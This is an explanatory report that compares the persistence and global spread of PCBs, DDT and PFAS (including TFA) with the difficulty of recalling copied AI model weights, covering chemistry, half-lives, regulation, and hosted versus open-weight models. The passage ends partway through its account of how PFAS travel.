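# PCBs, DDT and PFAS: chemicals that could not be recalled, and what they imply for copies of AI models

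## Three families of chemicals, and what an AI model is

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), the insecticide DDT and the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers mass-produced in the twentieth century. PCBs filled electrical transformers, DDT killed mosquitoes and crop pests, and PFAS kept stains out of carpets. Residues of all three are now found in water, wildlife and human bodies across the world, and nobody has found a way to retrieve them.

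Regulators classify PCBs, DDT and some PFAS as persistent organic pollutants, or POPs. These are carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, travel far, build up in living things and harm them. An international treaty, the Stockholm Convention, has governed POPs since 2004.

A trained AI model is a file that people can copy. Once many people hold copies, the model's developer may want them back, as governments and companies have wanted the chemicals back.

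### PCBs

A PCB molecule has two linked rings of six carbon atoms each, with chlorine at one to ten of the positions around them. There are 209 possible variants (Müller, Zehetmeier and colleagues, 2025, *Tailorable Nanoparticles for Magnetic Water Cleaning of Polychlorinated Biphenyls*). Manufacturers sold mixtures of them. Aroclor 1254, one of the best-known mixtures, contained molecules with one to seven chlorine atoms and was about 54 percent chlorine on average, according to *Relevance to Public Health*, part of the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry's profile of PCBs. The make-up of similar mixtures differed noticeably from lot to lot.

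The Swann Chemical Company was the first to produce PCBs commercially, starting in 1929 at Anniston, Alabama. Monsanto bought the plant in 1935, and by the 1970s it supplied nearly all the PCBs that American industry used. American output peaked at about 39,000 tonnes in 1970 and had halved by 1974. The Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination* puts total world production between 1,046,000 and 1,512,000 tonnes. The range is wide, presumably because the production records are incomplete.

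Buyers wanted PCBs because the liquids tolerate heat, resist chemical attack and barely conduct electricity. Those are nearly all the properties required of the fluid inside a transformer or a capacitor (a device that stores electric charge). Engineers call these closed uses, since the PCBs sit inside a casing. PCBs also had many open uses. The fact sheet *Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)(Arochlors)* lists plasticizers, surface coatings, inks, adhesives, pesticide extenders and carbonless copying paper. Builders put PCBs into caulk, paint, ceiling tiles and roofing from the 1950s to the late 1970s. PCBs in open uses are harder to recover, because they are mixed into materials such as wall paint rather than held in a transformer that its owner can locate.

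In a 1970s study, written while American industry was still using PCBs, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noted that industry codes such as the National Electrical Code specified PCB-filled transformers and capacitors under a number of conditions. The agency expected those codes to make it harder to cut PCB use quickly, and it also saw technical obstacles to substitutes.

After 1974, American manufacturers used PCBs only in capacitors and transformers. Production in the United States stopped around 1977, and a ban on manufacture followed in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Factories elsewhere continued making PCBs (Othman, Ismail and colleagues, 2022, *A Review of Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) Pollution in the Air*), though most producing countries had imposed their own bans by the 1990s. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in May 2001, with PCBs among the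 first twelve substances it covered. It came into force on 17 May 2004, with 2028 as the target year for eliminating the remaining PCBs.

### DDT

DDT, short for dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane, is a single compound made of two carbon rings, each with one chlorine atom, attached to a short carbon chain with three more. Chemists make it by combining chloral hydrate with chlorobenzene in concentrated sulfuric acid. The commercial product that farmers sprayed was a blend of up to 14 compounds, in which the active ingredient made up 65 to 80 percent, according to *Potential for Human Exposure*, a chapter of ATSDR's profile of DDT.

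A chemist first synthesized DDT in 1874, but nobody had much use for it until 1939, when Paul Müller, a Swiss chemist at the firm J. R. Geigy in Basel, found that it killed insects. The discovery won him the 1948 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. During the Second World War the United States began producing DDT in quantity to fight typhus and malaria abroad. After 1945 people used it on farms, in forests, and at home against moths and lice.

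DDT was cheap, it worked on a wide range of insects, and a single dose did little harm to mammals. It also stayed active long after spraying. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) lists this persistence among the reasons for DDT's early popularity, and notes that it later became a reason for public concern.

American farmers and public agencies used about 1.35 billion pounds (610,000 tonnes) of DDT in the thirty years before the government withdrew it. Domestic use peaked in 1959 at around 80 million pounds (36,000 tonnes). Production peaked in 1962 at about 82,000 tonnes, by which time growers could legally apply DDT to 334 agricultural commodities. Production peaked after domestic use because exports were growing. They rose from 12 percent of American production in 1950 to 67 percent in 1969, and much of the exported DDT was for malaria control. ATSDR gives a world total of about 2.8 million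 tonnes and attributes roughly half to the United States. If that is right, more than half of American output went abroad. Li and Macdonald's estimate of the world total is much higher, at 4.5 million tonnes, so the figure is no more certain than the one for PCBs.

On 14 June 1972 the EPA cancelled all remaining crop uses of DDT in the United States, effective 31 December. The order still allowed public health uses, quarantine uses and exports. The agency later allowed a few exceptions, including spraying against a tussock moth outbreak in Northwest forests in 1974. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to spray 450,000 acres of cotton.

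DDT has never been fully banned worldwide. The Stockholm Convention restricts it but accepts its use against insects that carry disease, mainly the mosquitoes that transmit malaria and the sandflies that transmit leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection. South Africa's experience helps to explain the exception. In 1996 the malaria programme in northern KwaZulu-Natal replaced DDT with a pyrethroid, a newer type of insecticide. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids then came back into the country, malaria cases rose sharply, and the authorities concluded that returning to DDT was their only workable option (Van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017, *Global trends in the production and use of DDT*). Mosquitoes have since developed resistance to DDT too, and several African countries have dropped it for that reason.

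Production has therefore continued on a smaller scale. It averaged 5,144 tonnes a year in 2003–2007 and 3,491 tonnes in 2008–2014, most of it in India. China stopped in about 2008, and since then a state-owned Indian company, HIL, has run the only registered production site in the world, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). HIL committed to stopping by 2024 but did not. *Beyond DDT* (Khare, 2025) reports that India extended the deadline to meet demand from export customers. The Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*, the notice for a September 2026 meeting of advisers, says the treaty's member countries have concluded that some of them may still need DDT, but only in very specific settings, and plan to review that need in 2027.

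### PFAS

PFAS are a much larger and looser family. *Global Disparities in the Regulation of PFASs* (Sharma, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that covers, with a few exceptions, any chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, either a carbon with three fluorine atoms at the end of a chain or a carbon with two fluorine atoms in the middle of one. Thousands of substances fit this definition, and by one estimate 4,730 of them could be on the world market. Toxicologists have studied only a few closely, chiefly PFOA and PFOS.

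The bond between carbon and fluorine is among the strongest in organic chemistry. Many PFAS repel both water and grease, and many withstand heat and corrosive chemicals. Few other materials combine these properties. Commercial production began in the 1940s, when DuPont started selling the non-stick polymer Teflon and 3M began making its own fluorinated chemicals. Manufacturers now use PFAS in clothing, carpets, food packaging, firefighting foam, aircraft, electronics and lithium-ion batteries. Some of these uses would be easy to give up, but others, particularly in health care and clean energy, have no ready substitute yet.

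Total PFAS production is even less certain than total PCB production, which is known only as a range. Many countries do not require companies to declare what they make or hold, and Sharma and colleagues describe information from developing countries as especially limited. Between 2000 and 2015, several large producers, including 3M and DuPont, stopped making PFOA, PFOS and similar long-chained compounds under pressure from American and European regulators, while production of certain PFAS rose in China and other parts of Asia. The Italian firm Miteni, which had contaminated water supplies in the Veneto region, sold its machinery and patents to a subsidiary of an Indian company, Laxmi Organic Industries, which has built a factory in Maharashtra to make similar products.

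Regulators have restricted PFAS a few compounds at a time. The Stockholm Convention added PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019 but still covers only a small part of the family, so international trade in most PFAS remains legal. The European Union has gone further, limiting PFAS in drinking water and adopting a restriction in 2025 on their use in firefighting foams. As of March 2026 it was considering a single proposal to restrict nearly all PFAS, with delays of up to about twelve years for uses that lack an alternative.

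| Family | Start of production or use | Main national or industry restriction | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Commercial production from 1929 | US ban on manufacture, 1979 | In force 2004; elimination |
| DDT | First synthesis 1874; insecticide from 1939 | End of remaining US crop uses, 31 December 1972 | In force 2004; disease control still permitted |
| PFAS | Commercial production from the 1940s | Withdrawal of major producers from long-chained compounds, 2000–2015 | PFOS from 2009, PFOA from 2019; most of the family outside the treaty |

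### Weights, copies and who holds them

The AI models in this report are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To use it, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a lot of simple arithmetic, and produces a likely next piece of text. It adds that piece to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The program that does the arithmetic is short, and versions of it are freely available. Nearly everything that makes one model more capable than another is in the weights.

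To train a model, developers set its weights to random numbers, then have computers adjust them slightly, over and over, so that the model's output comes closer to the training text or solved problems. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights then stay the same until somebody trains the model further. Developers also teach a model to refuse certain requests by changing these weights, so the file has no separate safety component.

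Copying a model is easy by comparison. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. They take up roughly 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The biggest models need several times that or more, but this is still an ordinary amount of data to send over a fast connection. Each copy is exact, so it can do whatever the original can, and so can a copy of that copy. No link remains between a copy and the original, so a developer who corrects or deletes the original changes nothing in a copy on someone else's machine. A copy on a disk does nothing until somebody loads it onto a computer with enough memory, which for the largest models means expensive hardware.

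With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model over a network. OpenAI released GPT-4 this way in 2023. A user's question goes to a data center, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. The developer can keep records of use, block a customer, replace the model with a newer version or switch it off.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2. Whoever has the file can run the model without telling the developer, and can train it further on material of their own choosing, including material that undoes its refusals. A license may forbid some of this, but the file works the same for people who ignore the license. (The term "open source" properly asks for more than open weights, such as the code and information about the data that went into training.)

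The distinction between open-weight and hosted models is not always clear in practice. Many people use open-weight models through a company's website without downloading anything, and a thief who steals a hosted model's weights can do whatever someone who downloads an open model can. It matters who holds a copy of the weights, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

PCBs, DDT and PFAS can no longer be recalled. Recall here means getting back, destroying or disabling what is already out in the world, as opposed to releasing no more of it. These chemicals had no agency, which is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of a goal and to change them when something gets in the way. Given that, what does their history show about AI models that people have copied?

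## Persistence: how long a chemical lasts, and whether lasting is itself a hazard

A ban stops new releases of a chemical but doesn't remove what is already in soil, water and animals. That amount shrinks only as fast as light, water and living things break it down. Persistence is a chemical's resistance to this breakdown. Chemists measure it by half-life, the time it takes for half of a given amount to break down. After two half-lives a quarter remains, and after ten about a thousandth.

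### Why the bonds hold

Most carbon compounds that end up in soil or rivers do not last long. Sunlight and water break some of their bonds, and microbes digest much of what remains. PCBs, DDT and PFAS last longer because of the chlorine or fluorine atoms attached to their carbon.

The electrons in a PCB's carbon rings repel the water molecules that might otherwise displace the chlorine. Bacteria that feed on ring compounds usually start by adding oxygen to two neighbouring carbon atoms that carry only hydrogen. Each chlorine atom can reduce the number of such pairs, so PCBs with many chlorine atoms tend to outlast those with few. Sunlight has little effect because PCBs absorb only a small part of the light that reaches the ground, and those in mud receive none.

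The bond between carbon and fluorine is stronger still. Hanekamp, Bergkamp and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The PFAS Conundrum*, a critique of the European Union's proposal to restrict nearly all PFAS. Fluorine draws electrons towards itself, which leaves it slightly negative and the carbon slightly positive, and the attraction between these charges strengthens the bond. Breaking it takes about 485 to 540 kilojoules per mole (the usual measure of bond strength), according to *Synergistic Approaches in PFAS Remediation* (2026), but the most energetic sunlight at ground level supplies only about 410. Microbes are also poorly equipped to break the bond. Living things make many compounds that contain chlorine or bromine but very few that contain fluorine, so microbes have probably had little occasion to evolve the necessary enzymes.

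Even when a chemical starts to break down, the product may also last. In soil with plenty of air, DDT loses one hydrogen and one chlorine atom and becomes DDE. In flooded soil, it swaps a chlorine for a hydrogen and becomes DDD. Both products keep the chlorine on their rings, last a long time and build up in animal fat, so DDT can disappear from a field while most of the contamination stays. This makes published half-lives for DDT hard to interpret. ATSDR notes that many soil studies track the sum of DDT, DDE and DDD, and that it is often unclear whether the missing portion broke down or moved elsewhere.

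Many PFAS also break down only partway. Microbes and oxygen can attack the part of the molecule that contains ordinary carbon-hydrogen bonds, but mostly cannot attack the fluorinated part. The fluorinated part often survives as a perfluoroalkyl acid, such as PFOA or PFOS, which is a chain of fluorinated carbon atoms with an acid group at one end. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, report that these acids break down slowly in air and hardly at all anywhere else.

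Hanekamp and colleagues object that persistence varies widely among PFAS, and they cite a review in which bacteria and fungi degraded some of them. But the same review found that this can happen without breaking any carbon-fluorine bonds. A PFAS may therefore count as degraded while its fluorinated remainder is still there, so estimates of how long the contamination will last need to include that remainder.

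### Half-lives in soil, sediment and the human body

Laboratories measure environmental half-lives by adding a chemical to samples of soil, water or sediment and keeping them in the dark at a set temperature. *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources* describes these tests as useful for ranking chemicals but poor at representing any particular place, because real half-lives depend on temperature, depth, acidity, oxygen and the local microbes. European law nevertheless uses fixed thresholds, classing a substance as very persistent if its half-life exceeds 60 days in water, or 180 days in soil or sediment, according to *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation*.

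PCBs far exceed that threshold. Cousins and colleagues estimate that they persist on land and in water for years to decades, and note that concentrations in soils and sediments have fallen especially slowly. DDT vapour is calculated to break down in air within days, but most DDT is not in the air. It binds tightly to the top layer of soil, where DDT and its products can remain for many years, potentially for centuries. In sediment without oxygen, DDT usually breaks down into DDD. Perfluoroalkyl acids in soil, water or sediment have no measured half-life in the ordinary sense, because the loss is too slow to observe. Cousins and colleagues suggest they last for decades, centuries or longer.

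Half-lives in the human body have to be considered separately, since the body can get rid of a chemical without destroying it. They are also easy to get wrong, because people with PCBs in their blood are usually still taking in more from food, so their levels fall more slowly than their bodies clear the chemical. In *Intrinsic Human Elimination Half-Lives of Polychlorinated Biphenyls*, Ritter, Scheringer and colleagues (2010) fitted a model to samples from 229 people in the United Kingdom, some taken around 1990 and others in 2003, to separate elimination from continuing intake and changes in body weight. The half-lives they estimated ranged from 2.6 years for PCB-52, which has four chlorine atoms, to 14.4 years for PCB-153, which has six, and 15.5 years for PCB-170, which has seven. Uncorrected half-lives in earlier studies differed by up to a factor of fifty for the same compound, and some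 were negative because the person's level had risen.

In *High serum PFAS levels in a population after exposure through drinking water*, Lyu, Harada and colleagues (2026) tested 17 women in western Tokyo for PFAS in 2020 and again in 2023, after the city had shut off contaminated wells. After correcting for the background exposure everyone in Japan has, they estimated half-lives of 2.7 years for PFOS, 5.1 for PFOA and 5.6 for PFHxS, a related compound. The sample is small, and without this correction the PFOA estimate would have been 8 years.

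Other perfluoroalkyl acids leave the body much faster. In *PFAS*, a report on a conference in Berlin, Kowalczyk, Abraham and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which one healthy man swallowed a mixture of 15 PFAS. PFPeA, which has five carbon atoms, had a half-life of half a day, while PFOA, which has eight, had a half-life of 2,011 days, or five and a half years. The kidneys return PFOA to the blood, but most PFPeA passes into urine. A chemical can therefore last almost indefinitely in a river and still leave a person's body within a week, provided that the person stops taking it in. Someone whose drinking water comes from that river remains exposed despite the short half-life.

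### What a half-life does to the total

Suppose that industry releases E tonnes of a chemical each year and that M tonnes are present in the environment. If breakdown is proportional to the amount present, the total changes at the rate

dM/dt = E − kM

where k = 0.693/half-life, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Starting from nothing, t years of steady release produce

M = (E/k)(1 − e^(−kt)).

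The total climbs until yearly breakdown, kM, matches yearly release, and then levels off at E/k. Here is the result for 100 tonnes a year over 40 years:

| Half-life | Present after 40 years of release | Present ten years after release stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 144 tonnes | 0.14 tonnes (0.1%) |
| 50 years | 3,070 tonnes | 2,670 tonnes (87%) |
| No breakdown | 4,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes (100%) |

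If a chemical has a half-life of one year, the environment never holds much more than a year's output of it, and nearly all of it is gone within a decade of a ban. If the half-life is 50 years, the total would take about 220 years after the ban to fall to 144 tonnes, the amount at which the short-lived chemical had levelled off.

Partial cuts in releases also work less well on a persistent chemical. In the fortieth year, only about 43 tonnes of the 50-year chemical break down, so if the government halved releases to 50 tonnes a year, the total would still rise. The same cut would halve the amount of the one-year chemical in a few years. If a chemical doesn't break down at all, any release adds to the total, so the only way to stop the rise is to stop releasing it.

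The equation treats the world as one well-stirred tank. Cousins and colleagues ran a somewhat more realistic model, with separate compartments for air, surface ocean and topsoil. They compared hypothetical chemicals with half-lives of 2 and 2,000 days, released at the same constant rate. The short-lived ones levelled off in 20 days, while the long-lived ones took between 33 and 48.5 years and reached more than 500 times the amount. The difference was less than the 1,000-fold difference in half-lives because some of the long-lived chemical left the model before it broke down, moving into deep water, deep soil or the stratosphere.

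In a second run, releases rose for ten years and then fell for ten. Concentrations of the short-lived chemical rose and fell with them. The long-lived one kept accumulating for more than four years after releases peaked, and it declined slowly after they ended. This follows from the simple balance, in which M rises as long as E is greater than kM, even when E is falling.

### TFA, a product of the chemicals that replaced CFCs

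Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is the real substance closest to the bottom row of the table. It is the smallest perfluoroalkyl acid, with one fluorinated carbon atom joined to an acid group. In *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*, Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024) could not identify any natural process that destroys a significant share of it. TFA dissolves in water, barely sticks to soil and ends up in rivers, groundwater and the sea. Reverse osmosis, which forces water through a fine membrane, can remove it from drinking water, but is expensive and typically wastes half the water. Burning the concentrate left over may produce fluoroform, a powerful greenhouse gas.

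Some TFA comes directly from factories. Much more of it forms when other products break down, mainly the gases in refrigerators and air conditioners, but also pesticides and medicines. Arp and colleagues quote the German Environment Agency's estimates for Germany of about 2,000 tonnes a year from refrigerants and foam-blowing gases, 457 from pesticides and 29 from human medicines.

TFA concentrations have risen nearly everywhere that researchers have measured them more than once. Arctic ice from before 1989 contains almost no TFA, while layers from 2015 and 2017 contain 0.13 and 0.15 micrograms per litre. Concentrations in surface waters around Beijing increased up to 17-fold between 2002 and 2012. Rain and snow deposited 22 to 30 tonnes of TFA a year on Germany in the mid-1990s and 68 to 98 tonnes in 2019. In the balance equation, k is close to zero and E has been growing, so the total is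 rising faster each year.

Manufacturers have repeatedly replaced refrigerant gases. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are poisonous. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced them and seemed safer until chemists found that CFCs reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFCs, and industry moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But many HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. A later amendment to the protocol requires countries to phase them down, and the expected successors are hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs).

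An HFO molecule has a reactive double bond, so it breaks down in days or weeks and has little time to warm the climate, but many HFOs break down into TFA. In *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe*, Holland, Adam and colleagues (2026) compared HFC-134a, long the standard gas in car air conditioners, with its usual replacement, HFO-1234yf. Between 7 and 20 percent of the older gas becomes TFA, over a lifetime of about 14 years, while practically all of the newer gas does so within about 12 days. World emissions of the older gas are still 22 times larger, yet they calculated that the newer gas is probably already the bigger source of TFA over Europe.

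HFO-1234yf has a much shorter half-life than the gas it replaces, but what it leaves behind is worse. Regulators who want to know how persistent a product is therefore have to consider its final breakdown product as well as the product itself.

### How harmful is TFA?

Experts disagree about whether TFA is harmful enough to living things for its build-up to matter. Some researchers, whom Arp and colleagues cite and dispute, consider the risk negligible. They project an ocean concentration of 0.2 micrograms per litre by 2100, while one species of algae showed no effect at 2,500 micrograms per litre. They also point out that concentrations in human blood are about one ten-thousandth of those that affect rats. Holland and colleagues are worried about TFA and study where it falls, but they find little evidence that it is toxic at present levels.

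Arp and colleagues reply that we should look for harm on land rather than in the ocean. TFA concentrates in plants, and soil near some fluorochemical factories already contains far more of it than the highest level that did no harm to crops in a long-term test. Ordinary soil contains close to that level. They add that the longest animal studies they found lasted about 90 days, whereas people will take in TFA all their lives.

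New evidence has since made regulators more concerned about TFA. In 2021, companies that sell TFA-forming products told regulators that TFA had harmed the development of rabbit fetuses. In June 2026, the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recommended classifying TFA as presumed toxic to human reproduction because of its effects on development.

A month later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) revised its guidance values. Cavelier, Coja and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Report on consumer health‐based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*, set an acceptable daily intake of 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, an amount that a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. They started from 8.6 milligrams per kilogram, a cautious estimate of the daily dose that lowers a thyroid hormone in rats by 20 percent. They divided this by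 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, and then by 5 because nobody had done a full long-term cancer study or properly tested for damage to the developing immune system. Finally, they converted the result from the sodium salt that the rats ate to the acid itself. The earlier value was 0.05 milligrams of the salt, or about 0.042 of the acid, so the new limit is a third of the old one. EFSA also set a limit of 0.07 milligrams per kilogram for intake on a single day, which it had previously thought unnecessary.

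For a 70-kilogram adult, the new daily limit is almost exactly one milligram. Arp and colleagues give an average of 0.9 micrograms per litre for German drinking water sources, so two litres would supply less than a five-hundredth of the limit. Food can supply much more. Kowalczyk and colleagues mention wine with up to 620 micrograms per litre, and about 1.6 litres of that would reach the limit. Cavelier and colleagues conclude that TFA is unlikely to damage genes and has little tendency to build up in the body. They also note that the blood levels at which animals showed no harm were several orders of magnitude above those found in people.

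So the people who call the present risk small have a good case, at least for consumers. But their case depends on present concentrations of TFA, which are rising, and there is no known way to bring them down. If a future study leads regulators to lower the limit again, as has happened with other PFAS, governments will be able to cut emissions but not the amount in the water.

### The dispute over persistence as a hazard

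Regulators usually assess a chemical by its toxicity, which they call hazard, and by how much of it reaches people or wildlife, which they call exposure. They treat persistence as part of exposure. Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, argue that this is a mistake. In regulatory science, a hazard is a property of a substance that has the potential to cause harm, however people use it. Persistence fits this definition because a factory cannot change a molecule's half-life by emitting less of it, and a long half-life makes exposure larger, longer and more widespread. Scheringer and Cousins conclude that persistent chemicals are inherently unsafe, whatever the current toxicity data show.

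The standard objection is that persistence can't be what makes a chemical dangerous, because sand, water and nitrogen are persistent too, and nobody wants to regulate sand for that reason.

Scheringer and Cousins answer that they are concerned about persistence combined with adverse effects. They limit the claim to organic chemicals other than polymers. Cells take up nearly all of these chemicals, and nearly all cause harm at some dose. Persistence keeps raising the dose for as long as releases continue, so more and more people may reach a harmful level. The claim does not cover sand and nitrogen, which are also poor comparisons because living things have always been surrounded by them and no factory is raising their concentration from zero.

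The reply answers the objection about sand, but if the concern is persistence combined with adverse effects, then persistence alone does not make a substance unsafe. The conclusion that persistent chemicals are unsafe regardless of toxicity data is therefore too strong. In the balance equation, even with no breakdown, the amount present is only the yearly release multiplied by the number of years, so a chemical that laboratories use by the gram could last forever and never come near a harmful dose. Nearly everything is toxic at some dose, but that does not establish that exposure will reach it.

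Hanekamp and colleagues argue that persistence is a physico-chemical claim, not a toxicological one, and that regulators must consider a persistent chemical's toxicity and its tendency to build up in organisms together before classing it as hazardous. For most PFAS, those data do not exist. Hanekamp and colleagues do accept that persistence becomes a major concern once a chemical is toxic at relevant concentrations. The two sides therefore agree on much of the science but dispute who should bear the burden while the toxicity data are missing.

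The history of CFCs is strong evidence against Hanekamp and colleagues on that question. CFCs have low toxicity and do not build up significantly in organisms, so they would have passed the test that Hanekamp and colleagues propose. The harm came from a reaction in the stratosphere that nobody was testing for, and CFCs reached the stratosphere only because they lasted long enough.

Cousins and colleagues had already made a more careful version of this argument in 2019. They treat high persistence as a proxy for effects that nobody has discovered yet. Tests can never cover every possible effect, so some chemicals will have harms that the tests missed. Stopping the release of such a chemical soon ends the problem if it is short-lived, but if it is persistent, the problem continues for decades. They propose regulating chemicals for high persistence alone, starting with uses that have alternatives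 or serve only convenience. Essential uses could continue, with measures to prevent leaks, until someone finds a substitute.

This argument is better than the claim that persistence is a hazard in itself, because it holds even if some persistent chemicals are harmless. It requires only a reasonable chance that some are harmful, and a large difference in how much remains after a mistake. In the worked example, 0.1 percent of the less persistent chemical is left after ten years, compared with 87 percent of the more persistent one. The argument's weak point is the estimate of the chance of harm. Cousins and colleagues call further harm from persistent chemicals highly likely, based on PCBs, CFCs, PFAS and others. But these cases are famous because they went wrong, and a fair estimate would also have to count the persistent chemicals that did no noticeable damage. The argument also leaves open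 how much a society should give up to avoid the risk, which depends on what the chemical is for.

The law partly recognizes persistence as a hazard in itself. *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals*, a review from April 2026, notes that the United Nations system for classifying chemicals still has no criterion for persistence as such. The European Union now has a hazard class for substances that are very persistent and very mobile, which requires no evidence of toxicity. In June 2026, ECHA's risk committee recommended placing TFA in that class and in the one for reproductive toxicity.

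## Spread: how the chemicals reached places where nobody used them

PCBs, DDT and many PFAS last for years or longer, so wind and water have time to carry them across the world. Scientists call this long-range transport, meaning movement by air, water or animals to places far from any use or release. A chemical that breaks down within hours stays close to where people release it.

### DDT in Antarctica

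In February 1964 William Sladen, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, collected six Adélie penguins and some crabeater seals in Antarctica. Both species spend their whole lives there. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *DDT Found in Penguins and Seals from Antarctic* (1965) reported that the animals' tissues contained parts per billion of DDT, although nobody had used pesticides where Sladen took the samples. Two laboratories had checked the result.

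In *Organochlorine Pesticides in Antarctica*, Tatton and Ruzicka (1967) tested whether the DDT might have come from the nearby American base at McMurdo Sound, using samples from Signy Island, on the other side of the continent. Their measurements suggested that the oceans and the atmosphere were spreading the pesticides worldwide.

The penguins still carried DDT four decades later. Geisz, Dickhut and colleagues (2008), in *Melting Glaciers*, sampled dead birds in 2006 at Cape Crozier, one of the places where Sladen had worked. They found an average of 262 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of DDT and DDE per gram of fat, significantly more than in 1964. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the 1960s laboratories did not report how much of the DDT in a sample their methods detected. But they would have had to miss more than three quarters of it for levels to have actually fallen.

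*A 50-year retrospective of persistent organic pollutants in the fat and eggs* reviews penguin studies from 1964 to 2011. Average DDT in penguin fat rose from 44 nanograms per gram in the 1960s to 171 in the mid-1980s, then declined slowly to 101. The peak came more than a decade after the United States stopped spraying DDT on crops.

### How PCBs and DDT travel through the air

In 1993 Frank Wania and Don Mackay published what became the standard account of how such chemicals reach the poles. They called its two parts cold condensation and global fractionation.

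PCBs and DDT are semi-volatile, so they evaporate slowly at ordinary temperatures. On a warm day, some of the PCBs in a field or landfill evaporate, and the wind carries them off. When the air cools, the molecules settle on soil, leaves, water, snow or floating dust. If the surface later warms, some evaporate again and travel further. Chemists call these repeated hops the grasshopper effect. Seasonal measurements reported by Othman and colleagues show this movement, with more PCBs in soil in winter and more in air in summer. A molecule that lands somewhere cold is less likely to leave, so cold regions can accumulate chemicals that warm regions lose.

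The hops also sort the chemicals, a process called fractionation. Each compound moves from the air to surfaces within its own temperature range. PCBs with few chlorine atoms are lighter and evaporate more easily than those with many, so they tend to go further before they settle. Wania and Su's *Quantifying the Global Fractionation of Polychlorinated Biphenyls* combined estimates of past emissions with a model of the world's air, soil and water. The model reproduced the pattern found in field measurements, with lighter PCBs making up a larger share of the total at higher latitudes.

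Cold mountains trap chemicals too, mainly through rain and snow. Chemists predict which chemicals they trap partly from K_OA, the ratio of a compound's concentration in octanol to its concentration in air at equilibrium. Octanol is an oily alcohol that stands in for organic matter. According to *Polychlorinated Alkane Profiles and Concentrations in Bolivian Andes Soils*, a March 2026 paper, mountains are best at trapping compounds with a K_OA between about 10^8.5 and 10^11.5. Compounds with a K_OA below 10^8 stay in the air at any temperature, while those above 10^12 mostly come down at lower altitudes. PCB-153 behaves like a compound in the middle range, and its concentration can increase with altitude.

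In *The unlikely fate of a term paper* (2021), Wania concedes several points about the theory. "Condensation" was an unfortunate word because it suggests vapour turning to liquid, and the air never contains nearly enough of these chemicals for that. Most researchers now speak of cold-trapping instead. Temperature also matters less than the 1993 paper implied. Concentrations can rise towards the poles simply because the chemicals break down more slowly in the cold. A mixture of PCBs can also sort itself without any difference in temperature, since the compounds that fall out of the air soonest land nearest the source. Finding lighter PCBs in the Arctic is therefore good evidence that they travelled, but weaker evidence that cold sorted them.

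Only some chemicals can travel as far as the poles. Wania and Su's model matched the Arctic measurements with only small fractions of the world's PCBs moving north. Most of the rest stayed closer to where people had used them.

Polar ice also releases some of the DDT it traps. Snow takes DDT out of the air, and glaciers store it until they melt. Geisz and colleagues estimated that the ice of the Antarctic Peninsula may hold 3.6 tonnes of DDT, and that melting glaciers along the coast release 1 to 4 kilograms a year. These figures are rough because they rest on measurements from the top six metres of snow. Tests on birds offer some support for the idea that the ice is releasing DDT. Seven of the eight birds that Geisz and colleagues tested near Palmer Station, on the peninsula, contained DDT that had not yet turned into DDE, even though earlier air and water samples had shown very little fresh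 DDT arriving.

### How PFAS travel

This account works poorly for the perfluoroalkyl acids, such as PFOA and PFOS, which carry an electric charge in water and hardly evaporate. So chemists had to look for other routes when the acids turned up far from any source, as Martin (2021) describes in *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants*.

One route is through precursors, which are other PFAS that do evaporate. The best known are fluorotelomer alcohols, used in many consumer products. Wind carries them until hydroxyl radicals, short-lived molecules that sunlight helps to form, turn them into perfluoroalkyl acids, which fall with rain, snow or dust. *Extending the Monitoring of Perfluoroalkyl Substances in Arctic Air* (Kasperkiewicz, Wania and colleagues, 2025) reports an abundance of both short-chain acids and neutral compounds, the class that includes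 these precursors, in 204 air samples taken between 2014 and 2023 at Alert, in the far north of Canada.

Factories also emit the acids directly. *Emission of Perfluoroalkyl Acids and Perfluoroalkyl Ether Carboxylic Acids to the Atmosphere* (Sha, Dalmijn and colleagues, 2025) reports between 6.5 and 2,900 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of PFOA per cubic metre of air in a residential area near a Chinese fluorochemical plant. The median at a monitoring station on the Norwegian island of Andøya is 0.11 picograms per cubic metre.

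Much of what factories release goes into rivers and then the sea. PFOA dissolves well in water, and slow ocean currents can carry it to the Arctic. Waves send some PFOA and similar acids back out of the sea, though for years scientists expected them to stay there and gradually mix into the deep ocean.

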